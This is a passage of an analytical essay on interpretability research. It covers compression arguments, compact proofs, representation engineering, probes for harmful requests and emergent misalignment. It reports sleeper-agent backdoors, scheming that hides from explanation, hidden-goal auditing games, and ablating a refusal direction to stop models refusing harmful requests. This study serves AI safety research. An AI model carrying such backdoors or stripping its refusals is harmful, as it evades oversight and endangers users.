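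## Whether a short explanation can cover rare cases

Someone who can predict most of a model's refusals may still miss the one dangerous request in a million that it grants. Hendrycks and Hiscott think that any explanation short enough for people to use will have gaps like this. In AI Frontiers they support this with an argument about size, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The abilities of an advanced model depend on a file of parameters that takes up a terabyte or more.
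2. An explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up about a kilobyte, or one paragraph.
3. The file is therefore about a billion times larger than the explanation.
4. If a paragraph could sum up the model, developers could probably have built a far smaller model that did the same things.
5. Much of a model's complexity deals with cases that no simple rule covers, so a short summary will leave those cases out.
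6. Risks often arise in exactly those cases.
7. So an explanation short enough to grasp will tend to miss what matters most for safety.

Hendrycks and Hiscott quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in a 2018 interview that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago". They also quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who wrote that trying to explain things leads learners to look for general patterns and may cause them to overlook exceptions.

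### What the size of a model shows

A system can have a short explanation and still need to be large. One sentence can explain that a telephone directory lists names alphabetically with a number beside each, but the directory itself can't be shortened to a sentence, because the numbers follow no pattern. Similarly, an account of how a language model looks up facts can refer to the facts in its parameters without repeating them.

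The size of the file also doesn't show how much of it matters for a particular answer. Only a tiny share of the features in Anthropic's substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku are active on a typical token. Most questions about a model concern one answer or one kind of behaviour, and an explanation of why Claude answered "Austin" can leave out the model's information about chemistry.

Hinton's remark is convincing about rules that start from pixels, but an explanation of a single decision can start from higher-level features. For instance, a car braked because its network detected legs and a face. Similarly, a driver who says she braked because she saw a child gives a good explanation without describing how her eyes work. The explanation of the car's braking covers unusual cases only if the leg detector also responds to legs in those cases. Researchers can mislabel what a feature detects, and have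 done so with features as simple as the ones Claude uses for addition.

Rare cases are not always complicated. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models that behave badly only when a trigger appears. One wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws if the year was 2024. One sentence can describe that exception, however rarely it occurs. Someone who chose what to include in a summary by how often it mattered would leave the exception out, but someone who cared about risk could include it while adding little length.

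The size argument is strongest against claims that a model *never* does something. Such a claim covers every possible prompt, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. A short explanation can still sometimes support a claim like this. A microwave oven doesn't run with its door open, whatever is inside it, because opening the door cuts the only path from the power supply. But in a language model, information can usually reach the output by several paths. The backup attention head in GPT-2 Small is an example. A correct explanation of one path therefore may not be enough to show that the model never does something.

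### Measuring what an explanation leaves out

Researchers can estimate how much of a network's performance an explanation accounts for. They first replace the output of some part, such as an attention head, with its average over many texts, which removes any information specific to the current text. They then replace it with whatever the explanation predicts, for instance by running a short program in place of the head. In both cases they measure the network's loss:

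share recovered = (loss with the part removed − loss with the explanation in its place) / (loss with the part removed − loss of the intact network)

If the intact network has a loss of 3.00, removing the part raises the loss to 3.40, and substituting the explanation lowers it to 3.02, then the explanation recovers 0.38 of the 0.40 difference, or 95 per cent.

However, this figure is an average. In a hypothetical set of a million prompts, 100 contain a trigger that makes the model behave badly, and the researchers' explanation doesn't mention the trigger.

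| Prompts | Number | Total loss added by removing the part | Total loss remaining with the explanation in its place | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 999,900 | 199,500 | 9,500 | 95.2% |
| With the trigger | 100 | 500 | 500 | 0% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 10,000 | 95% |

If the explanation had covered the trigger perfectly, the overall score would have risen only from 95 to 95.25 per cent. Even an explanation that scored 99 per cent would leave 2,000 units of loss unexplained, four times the trigger's share. The score would have to exceed 99.75 per cent before the researchers could be sure that they hadn't missed the trigger entirely. Researchers who already suspected a trigger could score those prompts separately, but they couldn't do this for a trigger they hadn't thought of.

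### The dispute over 99 per cent

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue on the forum LessWrong, Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda and colleagues debated how high the score needs to be. Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, both of Redwood Research, were the sceptics.

The scores they discussed were well below 95 per cent. They thought a program for strict induction would recover perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of what induction heads contribute. Nanda's best example was a head in GPT-2 Small that makes the model less likely to predict words that have already appeared in the text. His students could account for 77 per cent of the head's effect on ordinary text, or 30 to 40 per cent with a more specific explanation.

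The sceptics objected that most of a language model's performance comes from easy predictions, such as basic grammar. By this measure, the tiny GPT-2 Small already achieves most of GPT-4's performance. Greenblatt estimated that an explanation that recovered less than 98 per cent of GPT-4's performance would do only about as well as the older GPT-3.5, though he said he should double-check the numbers. An explanation that recovered 90 per cent might then cover only abilities that raise no safety concerns. He thought the right threshold for large models was about 99 per cent.

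Nanda called this a compelling point but doubted that researchers need anything close to 99 per cent. He thought that much of the safety-relevant difference between the two models comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, which researchers could explain without explaining everything else. He also suspected that some of the lost performance comes from clumsy replacements, which put the network into states it doesn't normally reach. Greenblatt and Shlegeris saw no reason to blame the method for the loss rather than the explanation. Nanda agreed that it would be very bad if the unexplained part contained a different algorithm. He thought 99.9 per cent might be needed for the most demanding use, listing all of a model's features and showing that none is deceptive.

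They also discussed a better measure, which uses a task that only the larger of two models can do. Suppose a small model gets 25 per cent of multiple-choice questions right, which is no better than guessing, and a large one gets 65 per cent. An explanation of the large model that gets 57 per cent right recovers 80 per cent of the difference, and none of that 80 per cent comes from basic grammar. Shlegeris and Greenblatt expected anyone who tried this to fail, and Nanda was not very optimistic either.

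In a comment below the dialogue, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind wrote that existing methods reach 99 per cent only by including a large fraction of the model in the circuit, so the explanation is no longer short. He guessed that this reflects real messiness in networks and that better methods won't remove it. His observation about existing methods is closer to direct evidence for Hendrycks and Hiscott's conclusion than the size of the file is, though it is one researcher's summary of methods available in 2023. Shah remained optimistic about interpretability because he wasn't convinced that useful work requires 99 per cent.

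How much of a model researchers must explain also depends on whether they want to find a problem or rule one out. Greenblatt and Shlegeris doubted that even much better interpretability could provide strong evidence against scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Scheming could occur in the unexplained parts of the model or, even if people understood every part separately, in unforeseen interactions between parts. But a single prompt that makes a model try to seize control would be strong evidence that something is wrong, and researchers could find such a prompt without explaining most of the model.

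### Proofs that use an explanation

A proof of a network's accuracy has to allow for the worst case, including rare failures that an average can hide. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network makes it easier to prove how accurate it is in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63. Running a network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works.

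Each network's attention head gives about 3.4 times as much weight to a number as to the number just below it, and it copies whatever it attends to. Because the head outputs a weighted mixture, a mixture of two smaller numbers can't distort the output more than the worse of the two would alone. For example, if the network answers 40 for every sequence ending in 25 that combines 40 and 25 with only 12s or only 7s, it must also answer 40 for the input 12, 40, 7, 25. A proof therefore needs to check only combinations of three numbers. An even shorter proof checks pairs and assumes the worst about everything else.

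| Method | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved | Quantities left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.31% | 16,000 |
| Check pairs | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

Understanding the network reduced the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of the same length, the guaranteed accuracy was higher when the explanation matched the network more closely. This is good evidence that a short explanation can support a claim about every possible input, at least for a very simple task.

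But an average guarantee of 95.31 per cent leaves nearly 800,000 inputs unproved. The networks must get most of these right, since their true error rate is under a tenth of a per cent, but a rare failure could be anywhere among them. In principle, the method can put a limit on any kind of failure with a formal definition. "Picks the wrong number" is easy to define formally, but nobody has a formal definition of "deceives the user".

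Accumulated errors are another obstacle. If 100 small errors each push a result up or down by 1 at random, their total is typically about 10, but a proof has to allow for 100 unless someone can show why they don't all push the same way. When Gross and colleagues simplified three matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. A large network has many more layers in which errors could build up.

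### Longer proofs and larger networks

Later work extended the method to harder tasks. Nanda and colleagues had described the inputs and outputs of the neuron layer in their modular addition network, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained this step for networks that use the Pizza method. Each neuron in effect computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and the layer adds these areas to approximate the total area under the curve. This let the researchers put an upper bound on the layer's error without trying every pair of numbers.

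In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied 100 networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. They used their explanation to construct a proof that ran about three times faster than trying every input. The proof guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks, but it guaranteed nothing for roughly half. They examined the failures and found that many of those networks didn't work in the way they had described.

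Wu and colleagues also tested an earlier explanation of the same kind of network, which had survived a series of causal interventions. Proofs based on it guaranteed nothing for any of the 100 networks. When they repeated the interventions on a network that could not work as the explanation described, the results still seemed to support it. So a successful proof can be stronger evidence than a successful intervention. But they warn that a failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the researchers may have turned a partly correct idea into a needlessly pessimistic calculation.

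*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for scoring any explanation of a mechanism on accuracy and simplicity. However, people have had to write a new proof by hand for each kind of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build these proofs automatically from a *crosscoder*, which is like a sparse autoencoder but covers several layers at once. The method gives meaningful guarantees within single layers of neurons, but not yet for a whole model, even its main test model, which has only 33 million parameters.

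Much of the error in that method comes from several features affecting the same neuron, so the researchers trained crosscoders to reduce this overlap. Keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron then preserved about 60 per cent of a layer's performance, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary crosscoder. As with the curve Claude uses to count characters, some of the complexity came from how researchers divided the model into parts.

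Results for language models that people use are less encouraging. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied the sparse autoencoders and transcoders that researchers substitute for parts of a model. They calculated the largest possible difference between the substitute and the original across a region of inputs around a given sentence, rather than the average difference on ordinary text. In GPT-2, the largest difference was substantial and grew in later layers.

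Retraining one substitute reduced the limit on this difference by about 90 per cent. Yet Ladner and Althoff could prove that only two or three of the 20 most active features for a sentence would stay in the top 20 throughout the region. They think this is partly because GPT-2 itself is sensitive to small changes in wording. If so, even a perfect explanation of GPT-2 would have to change with the wording. They can't yet verify a whole model. Their results are a good reason not to trust a list of active features in unusual cases, but they don't rule out a short explanation that would work.

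### Nobody proves a bridge safe atom by atom

In *Statistical localization in disordered systems, and dreaming of more realistic interpretability endpoints*, Dmitry Vaintrob describes arguing with enthusiasts and sceptics who agree that interpretability can make AI safe only by mathematically proving that a model's behaviour is safe. He thinks both sides ask for the wrong thing. Nobody asks for such a proof that the sun will rise tomorrow, and he compares the demand to asking a bridge expert to model every particle in a bridge and prove that it won't collapse in some way that models of the bulk material don't predict.

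Vaintrob bases his positive proposal on the physics of disordered materials, such as semiconductors with stray atoms scattered through them. In some of these, physicists can study one point while ignoring the details of distant atoms or replacing those atoms with a smooth background, which is similar to coarse-graining. He hopes for a similar result showing that a language model completes similar sentences in the same way, apart from small and simple differences. Researchers looking for deception could then ignore the simplest local interactions, because these would be too simple to carry out the reasoning that deception requires. He calls the post "half fever dream" and says he believes that tools of this kind exist but doesn't believe in the particular model he sketches.

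The comparison with bridges is a good reply to anyone who demands a proof about every parameter, but bridges also show how high-level models can fail. In 1940 the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State twisted apart in a moderate wind because its designers had not considered how the deck and the wind would affect each other. In 1967 the Silver Bridge over the Ohio River collapsed and killed 46 people after a crack about 2.5 millimetres deep broke a single steel bar. Engineers responded with wind-tunnel tests and regular inspections, which did not require them to track individual atoms.

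Engineers can rely on bulk models because they have tested a great deal of steel, and because the atoms in a beam don't tend to arrange themselves in ways that create hidden failures. Neither condition clearly holds for a language model. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built a hidden failure into one, and people who want dangerous help try thousands of prompts to find one that works. A failure that occurs once in a billion random prompts may therefore occur much more often in use. Vaintrob's proposal would address this only if his assumptions about the data also held for prompts designed to break the model.

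### What would settle the question

The most direct test of the compression argument is to measure how much longer an explanation must be to score higher. Researchers would choose tasks that only large models can do and find the shortest explanation that recovers 90, 99 and 99.9 per cent of the advantage over a small model. If the explanation stayed short, Hendrycks and Hiscott would be wrong about those tasks. If it grew nearly as large as the model, as Shah's comment suggests it would, they would be right, unless better methods changed the result.

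Rare cases need a different test, since an explanation could score 99.9 per cent and still miss them. One team could train models to misbehave under a rare condition, and a second team could try to find the condition by studying the models' internals. In the dialogue's harmless version, a model adopts a sad tone whenever a text contains incorrect code. A third team would search for the condition using only prompts and the models' answers. Comparing the second and third teams' results would show whether studying the internals helped.

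Greenblatt pointed out a problem with such tests. If the first team can use only simple training methods, the hidden behaviour may be easier to find than anything that arises naturally. If it can use any method, it may design behaviour to defeat the second team's tools. The results would be more convincing if the second team succeeded across a range of training methods, including some its tools were not designed for, and if it correctly recognised when a model had nothing hidden in it.

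## Whether it works better to start from the whole network

If explaining a neural network by its parts is like explaining a war by its particles, researchers who start from high-level properties such as honesty should get further than those who start from features and circuits. Hendrycks and Hiscott think they already do. They write in AI Frontiers that representation engineering has made models more honest and more resistant to attack, and has enabled them to unlearn dangerous knowledge, without a mechanistic account of how the models work.

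### From contrasting prompts to a direction

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) gave the approach its name. Hendrycks was the paper's senior author, and its reasoning is close to that of the war comparison. It cites Anderson's "More Is Different" and draws on a dispute in neuroscience. Followers of Charles Sherrington explain thought by the connections between particular neurons, while followers of John Hopfield explain it by patterns of activity across large populations of neurons. Zou and colleagues see circuit research as Sherrington's approach and recommend Hopfield's.

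To find a direction for honesty, researchers write pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they tell the model to act as an honest or a dishonest person. They run the model on both prompts and record the activations at the same point in each. Subtracting one set of activations from the other cancels most of what the prompts have in common, such as their topic and grammar. The researchers repeat this for other pairs and calculate the single direction that best accounts for the differences (their first principal component). Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough, and nobody has to label them as true or false.

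Suppose a layer has two neurons and the honesty direction turns out to be v = (0.6, 0.8). If a new text produces activations of 5 and 5, its honesty score is

0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7

Researchers can also use the direction to change what the model does. Adding 2v changes the activations to 6.2 and 6.6 and raises the score to 9. Subtracting 7v from the original activations gives 0.8 and −0.6 and lowers the score to 0. The subtraction erases whatever the activations stored along v and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged.

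In one test, Zou and colleagues gave the largest Llama 2 model multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which are designed to invite common misconceptions. The answer to which the model assigned the highest probability was right 30 per cent of the time. The answer that scored highest along a truthfulness direction was right up to 70 per cent of the time. They conclude that the model often knows the correct answer and is being dishonest.

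That conclusion goes too far. A model trained to predict text gives a common misconception a high probability because people often write it, and this is more like quoting than lying. When Zou and colleagues asked the same model how true each answer was, it got 59 per cent right, so most of the improvement didn't require access to the activations.

Zou and colleagues are more careful about evidence in general. They say that if a direction's score tracks honesty, this shows only a correlation. If changing the activations along the direction makes the model more or less honest, the direction has a causal effect. To show that the direction is necessary, researchers have to remove it and find that the model's honesty suffers. To show that it is sufficient, they have to remove everything related to honesty and then restore the model's honesty by putting back only the direction. Most of the paper's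 own experiments test for correlation or for a causal effect.

### Linear probes

A *linear probe* is an older and simpler tool. Researchers collect examples with labels, such as harmful and harmless requests, and train a formula to tell them apart using the activations h₁ to hₙ:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The numbers w₁ to wₙ define a direction, as in representation engineering, but here training finds the direction that best separates the labels. Running a probe takes very little computation. In Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, each layer passes on 3,584 activations, so a probe adds fewer than 4,000 multiplications to the billions the model already does for each token.

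Like representation engineering, a probe starts from a property that people care about, and it can be used without knowing how the network computes that property. Neel Nanda, who had once hoped to understand networks completely, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

### Detecting harmful requests

He changed his mind partly because of an experiment that his team at Google DeepMind published in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders, but they couldn't check the results directly because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. They reasoned that if autoencoders really find the concepts a model uses, they should help with some practical task.

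The researchers trained detectors to identify harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests that users had disguised with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. A request counted as harmful whether or not the model refused it. They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 1,014 more of the same kind. They then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks that were not in the training prompts. Some of the harmless prompts contained alarming text but asked only for something innocent, such as repeating the text in capital letters.

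Detectors based on a few features did worse on the unfamiliar prompts than a linear probe on the activations. The researchers had expected them to do best, because they would have less opportunity to pick up accidental cues. Each detector's score is the chance that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single feature could fit even the training prompts. A detector that used about 20 features was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Retraining the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap.

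The researchers also trained probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. This lowered the score by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by about 0.05 on unfamiliar ones, so the reconstruction had lost information that was useful on unfamiliar prompts.

The autoencoder did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of the features that best separated the two groups of prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless group contained questions. The researchers corrected this before the main comparison, and the correction probably helped the linear probe too. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could also reveal such flaws, and that autoencoders rarely performed best across a wide range of other detection tasks. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall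 that promising results kept disappearing once they looked hard for a good simple method to compare with.

This is good evidence that sparse autoencoders are a poor way to detect a property that researchers can already label, but much weaker evidence about how well they explain a network. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in the discussion below the DeepMind post that a probe used only as a detector isn't interpretability, because nobody uses the direction it finds. In his view, the experiment shows that this task didn't need interpretability.

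Another reader compared the researchers to a general with foreign troops whose idea of honour differs slightly from his own. The general should teach them his standards if he wants them to behave honourably by those standards, but he has to learn theirs to predict what they will do. The probe learned what people labelled as harmful, whereas an autoencoder might have found a slightly different concept that Gemma uses. The reader suggested testing whether the features predict the model's own behaviour, such as refusals.

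Probes can also suggest explanations. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the probe worked even when a jailbreak got the model to comply. He infers that the model still represents the request as harmful, and that the jailbreak interferes with a later step that turns this into a refusal. The probe's score shows researchers where to look, but it can't confirm this explanation alone, because information can be present in a layer without affecting anything later.

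### A change of priorities

Smith and colleagues announced that they would do less basic research on sparse autoencoders, though they still considered them useful for investigating puzzling behaviour. Nanda said the experiment was only one reason for the decision. Other attempts to use autoencoders had also failed, and the few successes seemed contrived or were limited to generating ideas. He thought that if the method were as good as people had hoped, finding uses for it should not be so hard.

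In December 2025 his team went further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks to working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. They now measure progress on test tasks that stand in for those problems. They also advise researchers to try simple methods first, such as prompting, probing and reading a model's written reasoning, and to develop more complicated ones only when these fail.

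Hendrycks thanked Nanda for saying this openly, since most people change direction quietly. But he thought the outcome had been entirely foreseeable, and noted that he had left interpretability off a list of important safety problems in 2021. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, makes the opposite complaint, that judging research by its practical results will crowd out understanding.

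Hendrycks can fairly claim to have predicted that complete reverse-engineering would disappoint. But the new policy holds representation engineering to the same standard as work on circuits. Every method must beat simple alternatives, and representation engineering doesn't always do so. AxBench (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, compared ways of getting two Gemma models to write about a chosen concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any method that changed the models' activations, whether the direction of the change came from contrasting examples or from a sparse autoencoder. Contrasting examples did better than autoencoders at detecting a concept, as they did at DeepMind.

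### Bad advice and the toxic persona

In these comparisons the researchers already knew which concept they were looking for. Sparse autoencoders did better in a case where nobody did.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*, where "emergent" means little more than "unexpected".

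In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, money and other subjects. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ways to make money quickly.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They gave the model 44 prompts before and after the harmful training and noted which features had become more active. They took the 1,000 features with the largest increases, added each one's direction to the original model's activations, and kept the ten that most strongly made it misbehave.

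The strongest feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others were related to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. The increase in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the others.

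Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it is first trained on. A malicious or sarcastic character is more likely to give bad advice about cars, so training on such advice strengthens that character, which then gives other kinds of bad advice. This high-level explanation can be understood without knowing what an activation is, but the researchers found it by searching through millions of small parts. They say they made faster progress this way than with simpler representation engineering.

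The explanation could also help detect the problem early. When only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, although the model still scored zero on the misbehaviour test. Misbehaviour appeared once the share of bad examples reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

But a top-down method also worked here. Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) subtracted a model's average activations during normal answers from its average activations during misaligned ones. Removing the resulting direction greatly reduced misbehaviour, even in models whose harmful training used different data. The autoencoder also gave an idea of what the direction meant, and it separated tendencies that the subtraction had combined. For example, the toxic persona feature increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, while one of the sarcasm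 features did increase factual errors.

Wang and colleagues admit that this was an easy case. They already knew about the misbehaviour and could produce it at will, and they were comparing the same model before and after a short period of training. No misaligned model behaved exactly as one would expect from any single feature. They think a fuller explanation may require circuits.

It is also possible that the personas describe the change without causing it. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether harmful training instead damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. The paper suggests testing this by adding a second training goal that preserves that ability. If the model still turned malicious, the damage would not be necessary for the change.

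*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the persona directions before any harmful training and compares their effects with those of random directions. This is a better test than looking for a difference after that training, because a direction found in a misaligned model could be a result of the misalignment.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four models with public parameters. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This partly answers the complaint that studying a network's parts leaves out causes in its training data, because the researchers used the parts to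 work out which data to examine.

### Replacing a spider with an ant

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) began with a theory about the whole brain, called *global workspace theory*. According to this theory, the brain does most of its processing in specialised systems that work separately. A small amount of information enters a shared "workspace", where many systems can use it at once, and people can report only what is in the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in Claude.

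They needed a way to find information that Claude could put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change in the activations would affect the final activations at the same point in the text and later, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of (change in the final activations ÷ change in this layer's activations)

J is a table of numbers because each activation can affect every final one. Combining J with the step that turns final activations into words gives a direction for every token in Claude's vocabulary. Moving the activations along the "spider" direction makes Claude more likely, on average, to say "spider" at some point. The researchers call this tool the *Jacobian lens*.

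One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and Claude answered "8". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations, changing nothing else, and Claude answered "6".

They tried this on 50 questions that require an unspoken intermediate step. The swap produced the intended answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70 per cent in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The "spider" direction might already have contained some of the answer "8", so they also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, as it should if Claude identifies the animal before it recalls the number of legs.

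A workspace should also make the same information available for different purposes. In one example, swapping "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across a wider set of questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the swaps' strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

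These directions account for surprisingly little of a concept's representation. The researchers recorded Claude's activations when they asked it to talk about a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split what remained into a part made from a few lens directions and everything else. The lens part typically contained only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance (the squared length of the whole pattern). The researchers then asked Claude to think of something, such as a sport, and tried to change which one it named. Swapping the lens part put the new item among Claude's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for a change of the same size to the rest.

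That difference is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had chosen the lens directions for their effect on what Claude says. The results for reasoning are better evidence. In those tests the lens part accounted for about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the final answer in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for swapping the rest. When the researchers stopped the rest from affecting later lens directions, swapping it changed the answer in 6 per cent of trials.

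The remaining variance contains information as well as noise. When Claude read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote in Spanish. So the information Claude uses to say which language it is reading seems to be partly separate from the information it uses to write in that language.

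Most of the activations are therefore as irrelevant to explaining Claude's answer about the spider as most particles are to explaining a war. But the researchers had to measure the effects of small changes inside the network to learn which few per cent mattered. They used a theory about whole brains to decide what to look for, then located it with calculations on individual activations.

As with the Dallas prompt, parasite features are less of a worry here, because the researchers calculated the directions from ordinary text and did not search for swaps that worked. The comparison with the brain is loose, because Claude has no obvious equivalent of the brain's separate systems, and within a single step information passes through its layers in only one direction. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe questioning the researchers during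 the study, which changed partly in response. They helped to develop the theory, so their questions were a useful check. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

### What a direction explains

A probe can detect harmful requests through a by-product that plays no part in the model's decision, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. In the discussion with Marks, another researcher reported that directions from linear probes were very good for detection but useless for changing behaviour. Subtracting the average activations of one group of examples from those of the other gave directions that worked for both detection and changing behaviour.

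Even a direction that changes behaviour may not explain it. Alcohol makes many people talkative, but it doesn't explain why a sober guest won't stop talking. If adding a direction makes a model lie, researchers have found one way to cause lies, but they still have to show that the model's ordinary lies happen that way. This is why Zou and colleagues' tests of removal and recovery are important.

Refusals come closest to passing. Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models and found a single direction in each by comparing average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Removing this direction stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. A large activation along the direction is therefore a proportional cause of a refusal, but it does not explain why one request produced a large activation and another did not. Explaining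 that requires tracing what feeds into the direction, as attribution graphs try to do.

Contrasting prompts can also isolate the wrong direction. Suppose researchers look for honesty using only questions on which the model and its users agree. A direction for "what I think is true" and one for "what the user thinks is true" would fit the examples equally well. Adding more examples of the same kind wouldn't help, and for some subjects nobody may know how to write examples that separate the two. Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in problems like this.

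He gives the example of a classifier that guesses people's jobs from short biographies. In its training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. Marks and his colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find features that looked related to gender and removed them, without needing any biographies of male nurses. This was a good demonstration of what understanding the parts can do, but other researchers later found that deleting words such as "she" from the biographies also worked well.

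How much top-down methods depend on findings about parts is partly a matter of definition. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) contrasts representation engineering with attempts to break a network into individual units. Zou and colleagues found their honesty direction without using any known circuit, but they had to choose a layer and a position in the text, and they relied on the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. That idea comes partly from research on word representations that predates the study of circuits in language models.

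Researchers who use sparse autoencoders rely on the same idea. A feature and an honesty direction are both weighted combinations of neurons, so the two groups are looking for the same kind of thing at about the same scale. They disagree about whether to name a concept and then find its direction, or to find many directions and then work out what they mean. The war comparison is of little use in choosing between these approaches.

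### A fair comparison

DeepMind's experiment compared the methods on a concept that the researchers could name and label, and the top-down method did much better. OpenAI's researchers studied a known behaviour with an unknown cause. Using an autoencoder, they found a possible cause that few people would have thought to write contrasting prompts for, but they did not run a controlled comparison of the methods. The hardest case is a model that may have a problem nobody has noticed.

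Marks and his colleagues have come closest to testing that case. They trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. Only some of the teams could use a sparse autoencoder. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that most teams succeeded and that one with an autoencoder finished first by a wide margin. But there were only a few teams, so the result may depend heavily on who was on them. Marks has also said that searching the training data by meaning, which requires no access to the model's insides, worked well.

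A larger version could settle much of the dispute. Organisers would prepare dozens of models, some with a hidden problem and some without. They would randomly assign teams of researchers to use either contrasting prompts and probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits, or only the models' answers and training data, with equal time and computing power. Each team would have to say what, if anything, was wrong with a model, predict how it would behave in untested situations, and then change the behaviour without damaging the model's other abilities.

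If the teams that used contrasting prompts did best even without being told which concept to look for, Hendrycks and Hiscott would have strong support for starting at the top. If those teams did best only when they knew the concept in advance, contrasting prompts would be a good way to measure and control known properties but a poor way to discover new ones. If the teams without access to the models' internals did just as well, neither kind of interpretability would have been worth the effort for these problems.
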